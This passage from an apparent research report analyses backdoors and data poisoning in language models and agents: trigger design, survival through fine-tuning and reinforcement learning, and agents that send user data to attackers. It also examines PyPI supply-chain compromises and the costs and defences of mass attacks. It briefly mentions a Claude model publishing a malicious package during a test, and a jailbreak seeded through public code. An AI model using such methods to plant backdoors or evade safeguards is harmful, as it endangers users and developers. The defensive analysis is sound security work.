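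A semantic trigger, such as the film director's name in the review classifier, already occurs in some ordinary inputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that these inputs must be rare, because a common trigger would visibly lower clean accuracy.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of trigger in agents that run commands on a computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of punctuation, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear on that company's computers without the attacker's help.

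In the largest finished model, the file path activated the backdoor on 92.7% of prompts and the rare string on 10.5%. A prompt counted as a success if the agent gave the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. The comparison is also not exact, because the path was part of the user's request, while the rare string was in text added to an unrelated task. The path trigger worked equally well with paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data, so the model had learned a general pattern.

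A trigger that occurs too often may expose the backdoor before release. The policy report *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that inserts security flaws whenever it recognises American software. If this happened too often in the developer's own tests, the attacker could use a secret passphrase instead, but would then need insiders to put it into each target's files. Alternatively, the backdoor could require two triggers at once, one of which never appears in the developer's tests.

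Some attacks need no trigger. If a model has learned to prefer one brand of printer, anyone who asks about printers may get the biased answer. If an attacker has made a model less accurate, every user is affected. Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage and systematic political bias relatively easy to detect, since ordinary evaluations can reveal them. The attacker also can't limit the effect to chosen users or turn it off.

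### Finding out which victims are infected

An attacker with many unknown victims may never find out which models have the backdoor. An attacker who writes a malicious loss function never sees a result. In the design by Rahaman and colleagues, the attacker behind the marked images can't see the training or the model's weights, and can only query the model after its release.

Testing takes many queries if the backdoor is unreliable. If it works on 10% of inputs containing the trigger, the attacker must send a model 29 such inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Checking 200 companies' models could take up to 5,800 queries. If the trigger is a rare string, it would appear in the logs of every company tested, including those whose models were never infected. A trigger that is an ordinary file path would attract less attention.

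A failed test is also hard to interpret, because the poison may never have reached the training data, later training may have removed the backdoor, or the company may be filtering the input. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who in 2025 put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek R1 trained on. The text let users get around the model's safety guardrails. The researcher could check the result because the public can query DeepSeek R1. But many models are closed to outsiders, so someone who poisoned a bank's internal model could not run the same check.

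Backdoors that contact the attacker avoid this problem. In *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a triggered agent sends the user's data to a remote server. In Hu and colleagues' attack, the agent fetches a script from such a server. The attacker learns from each connection that some model is infected, and may learn whose it is from the data or network address. The attacker can also rewrite the script at any time without changing the model again. However, they have to keep the server running, and the victim may notice the connection.

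### From poisoned pretraining to a finished chatbot

An attacker who poisons only a language model's pretraining data has no control over the later stages of training, any of which could weaken a backdoor. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. They use both for safety training and may add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks.

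*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports the first test of whether poison from pretraining survives fine-tuning and DPO. The researchers trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with poison at random positions making up 0.1% of the data. The poisoned documents looked like chats between a user and an assistant. They used the chat formats of five other models, because a real attacker wouldn't know the victim's format.

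| Attack | Trigger | What the attacker wants | Result after fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Yes | Gibberish | Persisted, with gibberish on up to 100% of prompts |
| Context extraction | Yes | A copy of the prompt, which may hold private instructions | Persisted, and beat a handwritten extraction attack in models above 1 billion parameters |
| Jailbreaking | Yes | Answers to harmful requests | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
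| Belief manipulation | No | A preference for one product, or a factual error | Persisted, with a consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

Only denial of service, the strongest of the four attacks, was tested at lower poisoning rates. It persisted with 0.001% of the tokens poisoned, and poisoning 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. These low rates may not be enough for the other three attacks.

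In the jailbreaking test, the trigger still changed the models' behaviour, but often by making them produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn a pattern this complex. They contrast the result with *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors did survive safety training. But Hubinger and colleagues had fine-tuned the backdoors into the models directly, using large amounts of malicious data. The belief result is also less certain than it looked in 2024, since instruction tuning removed most of a similar shift in the larger models that Graf and colleagues trained on planted comments.

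Hu and colleagues' agents went through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor changed little after the first of these stages:

| Trigger | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The attack rarely worked before fine-tuning because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format in which agents receive instructions. Fine-tuning on clean data taught it that format, which made the backdoor usable. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could easily have missed the backdoor.

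How the attacker wrote the poison strongly affected whether the attack worked. Some documents showed the behaviour in sample conversations, as in Zhang and colleagues' work, while others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. With the file-path trigger, the prose version succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and the conversations on 3.2%. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and zero. Hu and colleagues suggest the gap arises because clean conversations overwrite a learned way of responding but don't correct something the model has learned as a fact, though they didn't test this directly.

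Larger models were more vulnerable. With the prose documents and the file-path trigger, the rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. All three are small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in larger models.

The attack needs far more material than the 250 documents that were enough to produce gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant around 500,000 poisoned documents in the training data. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string, and the finished agent gave the malicious command on 1.4% of prompts. A run with 20 times as many documents produced the command on only 0.8% of prompts, so with one model per setting these low figures are mostly noise. They still suggest that a backdoor can survive in a weak form, since the same tasks without the trigger never produced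 the command.

### Three ways to compromise an agent

Boisvert and colleagues studied attacks on agents at a later stage, when a developer takes an existing model and fine-tunes it on records of an agent at work. They considered three points of compromise:

- The attacker supplies some of the records.
- The attacker publishes a model with a backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean records.
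- The attacker puts hidden instructions on a web page or in a tool's output. A stronger "teacher" agent obeys them while collecting records, and the developer then trains a smaller model on what the teacher did.

They tested all three on τ-Bench, which simulates customer service, and WebArena, which simulates websites. In each case the attacker wanted the agent to send private information to a remote server.

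| Point of compromise | Test | Poisoned samples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | τ-Bench | 100 (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| Training records | WebArena | 454 (1%) | 99.1% |
| Published model, after clean fine-tuning | τ-Bench | 50% of the data used to build it | above 90% |
| Published model, after clean fine-tuning | WebArena | 25% of the data used to build it | 100% |
| Web page or tool | τ-Bench | 200 (5%) | 100% |
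| Web page or tool | WebArena | 1,242 (2.3%) | 91.7% |

On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned records had no effect and 80 produced a success rate of 1%, but 100 raised it to 97%. A threshold this sharp is a problem for an attacker who gets no feedback, because they achieve almost nothing if they fall slightly short and can't tell how close they came.

The web page or tool suits a precomputed attack best because the attacker can write the hidden instructions before the developer collects any records, and needs no access to the training set. The attacker must still know which actions the agent can take and in what format, because the agent's software rejects invalid commands. If the trained agent later returns to the same page, the page also supplies the trigger, so one placement can serve for both training and activation.

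Hidden instructions can also mislead an agent that has no backdoor, so Boisvert and colleagues tested the smaller models before fine-tuning. At that stage, the same instructions succeeded 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. Training on the teacher's records therefore made the models much more likely to follow the instructions.

A trigger written in readable text needed less poisoned data than one made of random-looking codes. With 5% of the WebArena records poisoned and triggers 100 tokens long, the readable text worked 98.2% of the time and the codes 8.4%. With 25% poisoned, the codes worked 59.0% of the time, but the agent completed fewer of its ordinary tasks. The advantage of a random string is that it is unlikely to set off the attack by accident.

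The results for published models look strong, but the clean fine-tuning on τ-Bench was a fairly mild test. Only 70 of the 5,000 samples in the largest set came from the airline tasks that the agent was learning, and the rest were general examples of tool use. The backdoor also worked every time after clean fine-tuning on WebArena, which was a harder test because the clean data came from the same collection that the researchers had poisoned, with the malicious samples removed.

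Reinforcement learning did almost nothing to weaken the attack either. Boisvert and colleagues took a τ-Bench model trained on data in which 5% of records were poisoned, and trained it for three more rounds on 200 clean tasks. The share of ordinary tasks it completed rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on whether the agent finished its task, and the trigger never appeared in these tasks, so the model was never penalised for responding to it.

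### When fine-tuning removes most of a backdoor

A year later, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, got a very different result for fine-tuning. They put a backdoor into three models that fix software bugs, so that a certain comment in the code made the agent upload a file of passwords. They then trained the models as an honest developer would, first on clean examples and then with reinforcement learning.

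The middle columns of the table show the ordinary backdoor, which worked every time before the developer's training. The last column shows a version the attacker trained further before release to make it more durable.

| Model size | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | More durable, after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 76% |
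| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 36% |

In both papers, backdoors largely survived reinforcement learning, but the results for fine-tuning differed. It is hard to identify why, because the agents, tasks, triggers and amounts of training all differed too. The similarity of the clean data to the attacker's data can't be the whole explanation, because on WebArena the two were very similar and the backdoor survived intact.

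Zhan and colleagues offer a partial explanation. If L_b is the loss for the backdoor, L_c the loss on clean examples and η the learning rate, one step of clean training changes the backdoor loss to roughly

L_b(θ − η∇L_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η⟨∇L_b, ∇L_c⟩

A low backdoor loss means the model responds reliably to the trigger. A backdoor therefore survives better if its loss starts very low, or if the two gradients don't point in opposing directions. In the researchers' tests, models with a lower starting loss or less opposed gradients kept more of the backdoor. Someone who poisons only web pages can't measure either quantity in the victim's model.

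A developer who tested these models before adopting them would probably have rejected at least one. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard bug-fixing test when clean, but only 6.7% after the researchers added the ordinary backdoor.

Attackers who release a finished model have other ways to make a backdoor last. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) puts the backdoor in the parts of a robot-control model that fine-tuning changes least. After clean fine-tuning, the attack worked 95.3% of the time on one set of simulated tasks, compared with 31.7% for an earlier method. On real robots, it worked 79.8% of the time. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) trains a backdoor into an image model and then suppresses it before release, so that the victim's fine-tuning brings it back. It also cites earlier backdoors that become active only after fine-tuning. Testing a downloaded model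 before fine-tuning it may therefore miss such a backdoor.

These methods require a trained model that the attacker can modify and publish, so they don't count as precomputed attacks.

### Quantisation and removal

Many developers quantise a model before deploying it, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. Clifford and colleagues cite a backdoor by Ma and colleagues that is inactive at full precision and starts to work after quantisation. As with the compiler-activated backdoor described earlier, a test of the full-precision model would miss it. The result doesn't show whether quantisation would weaken a backdoor learned from poisoned web text or leave it unchanged.

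Changes during training are less likely to disable backdoors in the architecture or compiler, because these don't depend on learned weights. Childress and colleagues note that standard tests rarely measure whether a backdoor persists when someone adapts a model to a new task, so published success rates often omit the effect of a step that real models go through.

A victim who finds a backdoor may still be unable to remove it completely. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, calls removing a backdoor without damaging normal performance an unsolved problem. The tested methods reduced the threat but couldn't guarantee that a model was clean.

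### What the attacker does once and what recurs

The attacker chooses the trigger, writes the documents or code, and sets up any secret shared with a runtime extension only once. Malicious code also has to be accepted into a shared project only once, as long as nobody removes it.

For the attack to work on a company, that company has to collect the poisoned page, copy the architecture or install the library, and its later training has to leave the backdoor in place. Poison in an archived crawl can affect any new model trained on that crawl. A malicious loss function affects new models only while the developer keeps using it, and a malicious compiler adds a backdoor only to the models it processes.

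An attack usually has to be activated each time it is used. If the trigger is a rare phrase, the attacker needs a way to get it into each victim's inputs, which may not be possible in a closed system. If the attack relies instead on an ordinary file path or a changed belief, the victim's own users activate it, but the attacker has little control over when.

Checking whether the attack worked also takes repeated effort, but some attackers can skip it. A company that wants chatbots to recommend its printers may not care which chatbots do so. Someone who needs to get one threatening message past a particular filter has to know that the backdoor is there, and finding out may require showing the trigger to the filter's owner.

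## How one compromised software package reaches many organisations

Malicious training code has to get onto other people's computers, and the easiest route is probably a package they already install. In 2026, attackers took over several packages used by AI developers. The code they added was meant to steal credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let people and programs log in), but the incidents show how far one package can spread malicious code.

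Most Python developers download packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public archive. If they don't specify a version, the installer fetches the newest one. Anyone who can publish a new version of a popular package can therefore get code onto many machines within minutes.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets an application use AI models from many providers. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) reports that LiteLLM has over 95 million downloads a month.

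The attack began with a different product, Trivy, which checks software for security flaws. According to Datadog Security Labs, a group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy and several other developer tools before reaching PyPI. Trend Micro found that the campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure.

LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy in its build system, the automated system that tests the software and publishes new versions. The company's founders describe three mistakes in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The build system didn't specify which version of Trivy to use, so it ran the compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment. That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI. The founders believe the compromised scanner read those credentials and gave the attackers access to them.

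LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on March 24, 2026, bypassing the build system. That version had malicious code in one of LiteLLM's own files. Version 1.82.8, uploaded soon after, also added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, even if the program never uses LiteLLM. The code collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a server with a name similar to LiteLLM's. The attackers didn't change the source code on GitHub, so a developer who reviewed it there would have found nothing wrong.

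Rahaman and colleagues' AiSPY paper dates this incident to 2024, which is an error.

### Four accounts of the exposure

LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, and most news reports repeat this, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a much longer time. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, and the security firm Snyk, in *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026), both investigated the attack and give their own figures.

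| Account | Time available | Malicious downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | about 40 minutes | not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | about 47,000 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | over 119,000 |
| Snyk | about 3 hours | not given |

PyPI's figures are probably the most reliable, because its staff received the reports and imposed the quarantine that stopped further downloads. In its timeline, the first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, so nobody had reported the malware after 40 minutes. LiteLLM's advice is also more cautious than its headline figure, and covers anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day.

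### How many organisations lost data

In August 2026, two security companies published analyses of files the attackers had collected. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes an archive of 433,909 files. The company traced 118,829 sets of build-machine data to 2,488 corporate domains, an average of about 48 per domain. That average is plausible because an automated build may reinstall its packages every time it runs.

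CloudSEK, the other company, counted more than 2,500 organisations. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) cautions that CloudSEK's totals "are not a victim count". An organisation can appear in the files without anyone having used its credentials. But GitGuardian's *Inside the LiteLLM Hack* (2026) notes that many of the files contain nothing to identify their owner, so some affected organisations are probably missing. Hudson Rock calls the material "LiteLLM/Trivy data", so part of it may come from the earlier Trivy breach.

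ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* (2026) reports that 434,000 build pipelines may have been exposed, but that figure appears to be the number of files rather than pipelines.

Despite these doubts, one package seems to have exposed a great many organisations in a few hours. For comparison, Carlini and colleagues counted just over 800 downloads of ten image datasets in six months.

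### Microsoft's Agent Framework

On November 17, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's official toolkit for building AI agents. Researchers suspect that someone gained access to an account with permission to publish it, according to Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026). PyPI quarantined version 1.26.1 after 31 minutes, but the attacker could still publish and released version 1.26.2 two minutes later. PyPI removed that version after about eight minutes. Both versions ran at Python start-up and loaded the genuine framework, which kept working normally.

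Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) gives the package's monthly downloads, across all versions, as 192,534. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) estimates that people downloaded the malicious versions around 150 times, based on about 6,900 downloads a day, or 287 an hour. At that rate, the first malicious version would have had 148 downloads in the 31 minutes it was available, so the estimate seems to leave out the second. Including the second version's eight minutes gives about 187. On either estimate, the monthly figure overstates the number of victims at least a thousandfold.

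A rough formula explains the difference:

malicious downloads ≈ r × t × u

Here r is the package's normal download rate, t is how long the malicious version was available, and u is the share of downloads that take the newest version. PyPI used the same reasoning for LiteLLM, which people normally install about 1,700 times a minute, or about 258,000 times in 2 hours 32 minutes. There were 119,000 malicious downloads, so PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of installs took the newest version. TechRadar's estimate in effect sets u to 100%. If Agent Framework's users behave like LiteLLM's, the true number of malicious downloads is between 75 and 95.

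Download counts can also overstate the number of victims. A build system that runs 50 times a day may download a package 50 times, and security companies download new packages to examine them. For example, *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) describes an accident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which a Claude model published a malicious package to PyPI during a cybersecurity test. Fifteen real systems ran it within an hour, including a security company's malware scanner. But download counts can understate the number of victims too, because a company may download a package once and copy it to hundreds of machines.

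### Pinned versions, mirrors and automatic updates

Developers can pin a package by naming the exact version to install. A lock file pins every package a project uses and records a hash of each one, so the installer rejects a changed file. In March, customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image (a bundle of the program and everything it needs) were safe because the image pinned its packages.

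IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* claims that lock files would not have protected users of Agent Framework, because the malicious versions came from the genuine publisher. That seems wrong for existing lock files. A project locked to version 1.26.0 would have kept installing that version, and would have been exposed only if someone had updated the lock file while a malicious version was available.

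Developers who pin only the packages they choose can still install a compromised one, because those packages install others. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. A developer who installed one of those could have installed the malware too, without knowing about LiteLLM.

Some companies install packages from a mirror, their own copy of part of PyPI. In a Help Net Security interview about the Microsoft attack, Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends a mirror that contains only approved versions. This helps if somebody checks each new version or waits before approving it. A mirror that copies everything automatically could make matters worse, because it might still supply a malicious version after PyPI has removed it.

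Automatic updates expose a company to each malicious release during the short period before anyone notices it, but turning them off delays security fixes. As a compromise, PyPI suggests setting the installer to ignore any version less than, say, three days old. A three-day delay would have blocked the March release of LiteLLM and the two releases of Agent Framework. It would not help against malicious code that nobody notices for a week.

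### Further compromised packages

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but attackers compromised it again on October 21, 2026. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that this time its own release system built, signed and published the malicious version. GitGuardian traces the attack to an administrative key exposed in a public repository. The file containing the key was later deleted, but nobody revoked the key, and it still worked more than four months later.

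The malicious version was on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The public Docker images, which had been safe in March, included it for over two and a half hours under general labels such as "latest". Users who had pinned an older image would have avoided it.

Other packages used by people who work with data or AI have had similar problems:

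- In December 2024, attackers added a cryptocurrency miner to Ultralytics, a popular library for image recognition. PyPI later published an analysis of the attack.
- In May 2026, a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud compromised over 170 JavaScript packages and two on PyPI, including the official package for using Mistral's models, as LiteLLM reported when it checked its own exposure.
- The attacker behind a malicious release of elementary-data exploited a flaw in the project's build system and forged a signed release, according to StepSecurity's *elementary-data compromised on PyPI and GHCR*. The code stole credentials, and the project's "latest" Docker image contained it too.
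- The Hades packages of June 2026 also stole credentials. OSV's *MAL-2026-5324* (2026) describes one of them, pyphetools 0.9.120, which ran its malicious code every time Python started.

### No reported changes to training

The malware reported in these incidents stole credentials, except for the cryptocurrency miner in Ultralytics. None of the published accounts describes a package that altered a model's training or planted a backdoor in a model.

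Security researchers analysed the malicious packages, so their accounts are fairly good evidence of what the packages contained, but weaker evidence of what happened next, because the researchers did not inspect the victims' models. In October, part of the LiteLLM malware repeatedly checked a file on GitHub for the address of more code to run. The file was empty when the security company Socket looked at it, but the attackers could have changed it later. In principle, they could have used it to deliver code that tampers with training, as a malicious loss function does.

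Such code would have to reach a computer that trains models. LiteLLM and Agent Framework are mainly for using finished models, and many organisations probably don't install them on the computers they use for training. If an organisation does, a file that Python runs at start-up would also run inside the training program. The 2,488 domains are therefore better evidence of how widely a package can spread than of how many training runs an attacker could have changed.

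Malicious code that alters a loss function would also have to stay installed while the model trains, possibly for weeks, whereas a credential stealer can finish within seconds. Many victims will remove the package once a warning goes out.

A training attack might take much longer to discover than a credential stealer, though. FutureSearch found the March malware after what it calls "mysterious process explosions" on a computer, but an altered loss function doesn't have to start extra programs or contact a server.

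### From stolen credentials to data and models

Stolen credentials can let attackers into systems that never installed the malicious package. The March attack on LiteLLM, for example, used credentials stolen through Trivy. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) reports that in May 2026 attackers stole credentials through TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, and used them to publish a malicious code editor extension. They then used the extension to break into GitHub itself.

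Removing a malicious package doesn't cancel credentials attackers have already copied. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some keys from the March attack still worked in August, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply chain attack sees terabytes of data*. The attackers moved much faster in October. Within about four and a half hours they were testing stolen Amazon cloud keys and checking whether the keys gave access to AI models, apparently so that they could run the models at the owners' expense.

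Some stolen credentials could also give access to training data or stored models. The Agent Framework malware looked for Hugging Face credentials and tried to obtain new tokens for Azure's storage and AI services, though nobody has confirmed that Azure issued any. An attacker whose credential only allowed reading could copy a dataset or model, while one with permission to write could add poisoned examples or replace a model file with one that has a backdoor.

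Write access to a company's cleaned training dataset would remove most of the uncertainty in poisoning a model through the web. Graf and colleagues estimate that someone posting comments would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into a training set. An attacker with write access could add 250 documents directly, and could have written them long before the credentials were stolen. But the attacker would first have to find the right dataset among each company's files and add the documents before training began. That work would differ at every company, so it is much harder to reuse than the package that stole the credentials.

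## How the threat model and the defences change

A threat model usually describes one attacker and one victim. When the attacker can reuse an attack, the number of victims also matters, because it affects the resources the attack requires, whom it harms and how soon someone discovers it.

### Cost per victim

Suppose that preparation costs F, each victim costs a further v, and the attack affects N victims. The whole attack costs F + vN, so the cost per victim is

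F/N + v

In an invented example, an attacker spends $200,000 writing a malicious training library and getting developers to adopt it. If a victim's model is a public chatbot, a script can test it for the backdoor and submit the trigger for $100. If the model is closed to outsiders, the attacker has to research the company and perhaps bribe an employee, which costs $20,000 each time.

| Victims | Cost per victim, public chatbots | Cost per victim, closed models |
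|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,100 | $220,000 |
| 10 | $20,100 | $40,000 |
| 100 | $2,100 | $22,000 |
| 1,000 | $300 | $20,200 |
| 10,000 | $120 | $20,020 |

For closed models the cost never falls below $20,000, however far the library spreads.

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research studied this difference in ordinary cybercrime in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014). He calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of victims adds very little to the total cost, or C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N). The cost of a non-scalable attack is proportional to the number of victims. In the example, going from 10 public chatbots to 20 raises the total from $201,000 to $202,000. Going from 1,000 closed models to 2,000 nearly doubles it, from $20.2 million to $40.2 million. So early preparation doesn't make an attack scalable if attacking each victim still takes a lot of work.

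Herley considers scalable attacks a minority, because any effort that an attacker can't automate grows with the number of victims. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) give the example of a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. An attacker who learns the name may occasionally get into an account, but learning the dogs' names for a million customers would cost far more than it is worth.

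An attacker who wants money also needs the average gain to exceed the average cost, counting the attempts that fail. With 1,000 public chatbots, the average gain must exceed $300 per chatbot. If only one chatbot in 100 earns the attacker anything, that one must bring in over $30,000. Herley argues that turning access into money is much harder than it looks, and cites a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 but apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. A backdoor in a stranger's image classifier seems even harder to sell, which may be one reason why the packages that attackers compromised in 2026 stole credentials and did not tamper with training.

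If each victim takes a lot of work, the attacker also has to pick out the few who are worth it. Suppose one organisation in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker can afford one success in 20 attempts. By Herley's formula, the attacker needs some visible sign that is 500 times more common among the worthwhile victims than among the rest. The task gets harder as such victims get rarer. A sign that is right 90% of the time when one organisation in 100 is worth attacking would be right less than 1% of the time if only one in 100,000 were. (Herley gives 0.09%, using an approximation that breaks down at the higher density. Bayes' theorem gives about 0.9%.)

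These limits apply to attackers who want a profit. An intelligence agency, or a protest campaign such as Poison Fountain, may be willing to lose money.

The formula also helps in comparing defences. If stricter code review doubled F in the example, the cost per victim for 1,000 chatbots would rise from $300 to $500. Adding $5,000 to v instead would raise it to $5,300. Defences that make the attacker do new work for every victim are therefore much better at stopping mass attacks, as long as the defenders can afford them.

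### Victims nobody chose

Small organisations often assume that nobody would bother to attack them, and they are mostly right about targeted attacks. Herley argues in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) that an attacker who has to work on each victim must choose victims of above-average value, who are few. For example, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth.

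Being an unlikely target doesn't protect an organisation from a reused attack, because the attacker doesn't choose the victims. A clinic with three programmers can install the same malicious library as a large bank. The clinic may never be harmed by a backdoor with a rare trigger, since nobody is likely to spend $20,000 on getting the trigger into its system. It is more exposed to attacks that need no further work from the attacker, such as those that steal credentials, reduce accuracy, bias answers or use triggers that turn up in ordinary inputs.

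### Failures that happen together

Suppose each of 100 organisations has a 1% chance of ending up with a backdoored model. If the risks are independent, one organisation is affected on average, and the chance that ten or more are affected is less than one in a million. If the whole risk comes from one library that they all use, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 are affected at once.

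Poisoning data that several suppliers use also weakens backup systems. A company might run two harmful-content filters from different suppliers so that one can catch what the other misses. If each has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor and the risks are independent, the chance that both contain one is 0.01%. If both suppliers trained on the same poisoned pages, that chance could be as high as 1%, and the same trigger would get past both filters. The actual figure would probably be somewhere in between, because suppliers filter their data differently.

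Banerjee and Aarne describe an extreme, speculative scenario in which millions of engineers use a subverted coding agent for nine months before its developer discovers the problem. By then nobody can tell which code is safe, so governments and companies have to rewrite years of software. The scenario shows how a second layer of reuse can multiply the damage, since one poisoned model writes code for thousands of organisations that never trained a model.

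### What secrecy still protects

Many companies keep their models' architecture, data and training settings secret. This hinders an attacker who has to tailor poisoned data to a particular model, but it does little against poisoned data that teaches a model a fixed response to a fixed trigger. Souly and colleagues backdoored models of very different sizes with the same number of poisoned documents. Secrecy also does little against a malicious loss function or runtime extension, which can read the details it needs once it is running.

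Herley mentions address space layout randomisation as a defence that does make mass attacks harder. It puts a program's code and data at different memory addresses on each computer, so an attacker whose exploit relies on a fixed address has to find that address again each time, and the attack no longer scales. An unusual, secret architecture doesn't give the same protection against simple poisoned text, because the attacker doesn't need to know the architecture.

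Secrecy is more useful at other stages of the pipeline. An attacker who doesn't know a company's data filters can't calculate how many pages to publish, and one who can't query the finished model may never learn whether the attack worked.

### One discovery can warn every victim

Reuse has a serious disadvantage for the attacker because, as Herley points out, scalable attacks are very visible and alert defenders everywhere. If 1,000 organisations install the same malicious file, any one of them can find it and publish its hash so the others can search their own systems for it.

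Suppose each victim has only a 0.1% chance of noticing the attack in a given month. The chance that at least one of N victims notices is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^N

If each victim has a 0.1% chance of detecting the attack, the chance that at least one detects it is 63% with 1,000 victims and more than 99% with 5,000. This calculation assumes that the victims check independently. If they all rely on the same scanner and it can't detect the attack, having more victims doesn't make detection more likely.

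This worked well in the March attack on LiteLLM, when one company's report led PyPI to stop the downloads for everybody. A poisoned model is harder to fix, because uninstalling a malicious library doesn't remove a backdoor the model has already learned. The victim may have to retrain the model. It also has to know which models it trained with that library, or on a particular set of web pages, and many organisations probably don't keep such records.

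An attacker can make copies less alike, but this usually has drawbacks. Giving each company's poison a different trigger would require a separate set of documents for each company, and the attacker can't control which company collects which set. Someone who finds a copy may also learn only part of the attack. For example, the runtime extension that Rahaman and colleagues built doesn't contain the trigger.

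Victims also have to tell one another what they find. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US Department of Homeland Security set up an information-sharing centre for AI, where frontier developers and national security agencies would exchange warnings. This would help the largest developers, but small organisations would need the warnings too, because a reused attack also reaches them.

### ImpNet's map of the pipeline

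Defenders who have been warned what to look for still need to know where to look, and Clifford and colleagues drew up their map of the pipeline to show them. Letters A to X mark the places where an attacker could insert a backdoor, and numbers 1 to 24 mark the places where a defender could inspect the system. The table groups both by stage.

| Stage | Where an attacker could insert a backdoor | Where a defender could look |
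|---|---|---|
| Data | A–F: the original data, then cleaning, splitting, preprocessing (of test and training data) and sampling | 1–7: the data at each of these steps |
| Architecture | G: the design and its code | 8–9: the design settings and the code |
| Compilation | H–L: each translation between the model's code and the form that runs | 10–13: the compiler's source code and three intermediate versions of the model |
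| Training | M–P: initial weights, training settings, the training itself, the trained weights | 14–16: initial weights, training settings, trained weights |
| Weight optimisation | Q–R: quantisation and similar steps, and the resulting weights | 17: the resulting weights |
| Deployment | S–X: hardware, runtime, the model in the runtime's format, machine code, operating system, inputs | 18–24: the same six, and the model's outputs as an outsider sees them |

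An inspection can't find a backdoor that the attacker inserts later. If a company audits its images at point 4 and the sampling software then reorders them maliciously at F, the audit will find nothing, though a check of the batches at point 7 might. An inspection after the insertion can find the backdoor only if it leaves a trace that somebody can recognise at that point.

Clifford and colleagues argue that some backdoors, including their own ImpNet, leave no such trace, and that a defender can reliably detect them only at the stage where the attacker inserts them. For ImpNet, the defender would have to read the compiler's source code (point 10).

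The argument is strong as practical advice, but it doesn't prove that later detection is impossible. Clifford and colleagues found traces of ImpNet in the machine code, because they knew what to look for. They also describe a check that works on live inputs. The defender runs the model on the original input and again with a little random noise added, and becomes suspicious if the answers are completely different. The noise destroys ImpNet's delicate trigger but shouldn't much change the answer to an input without one. However, the check doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives noise.

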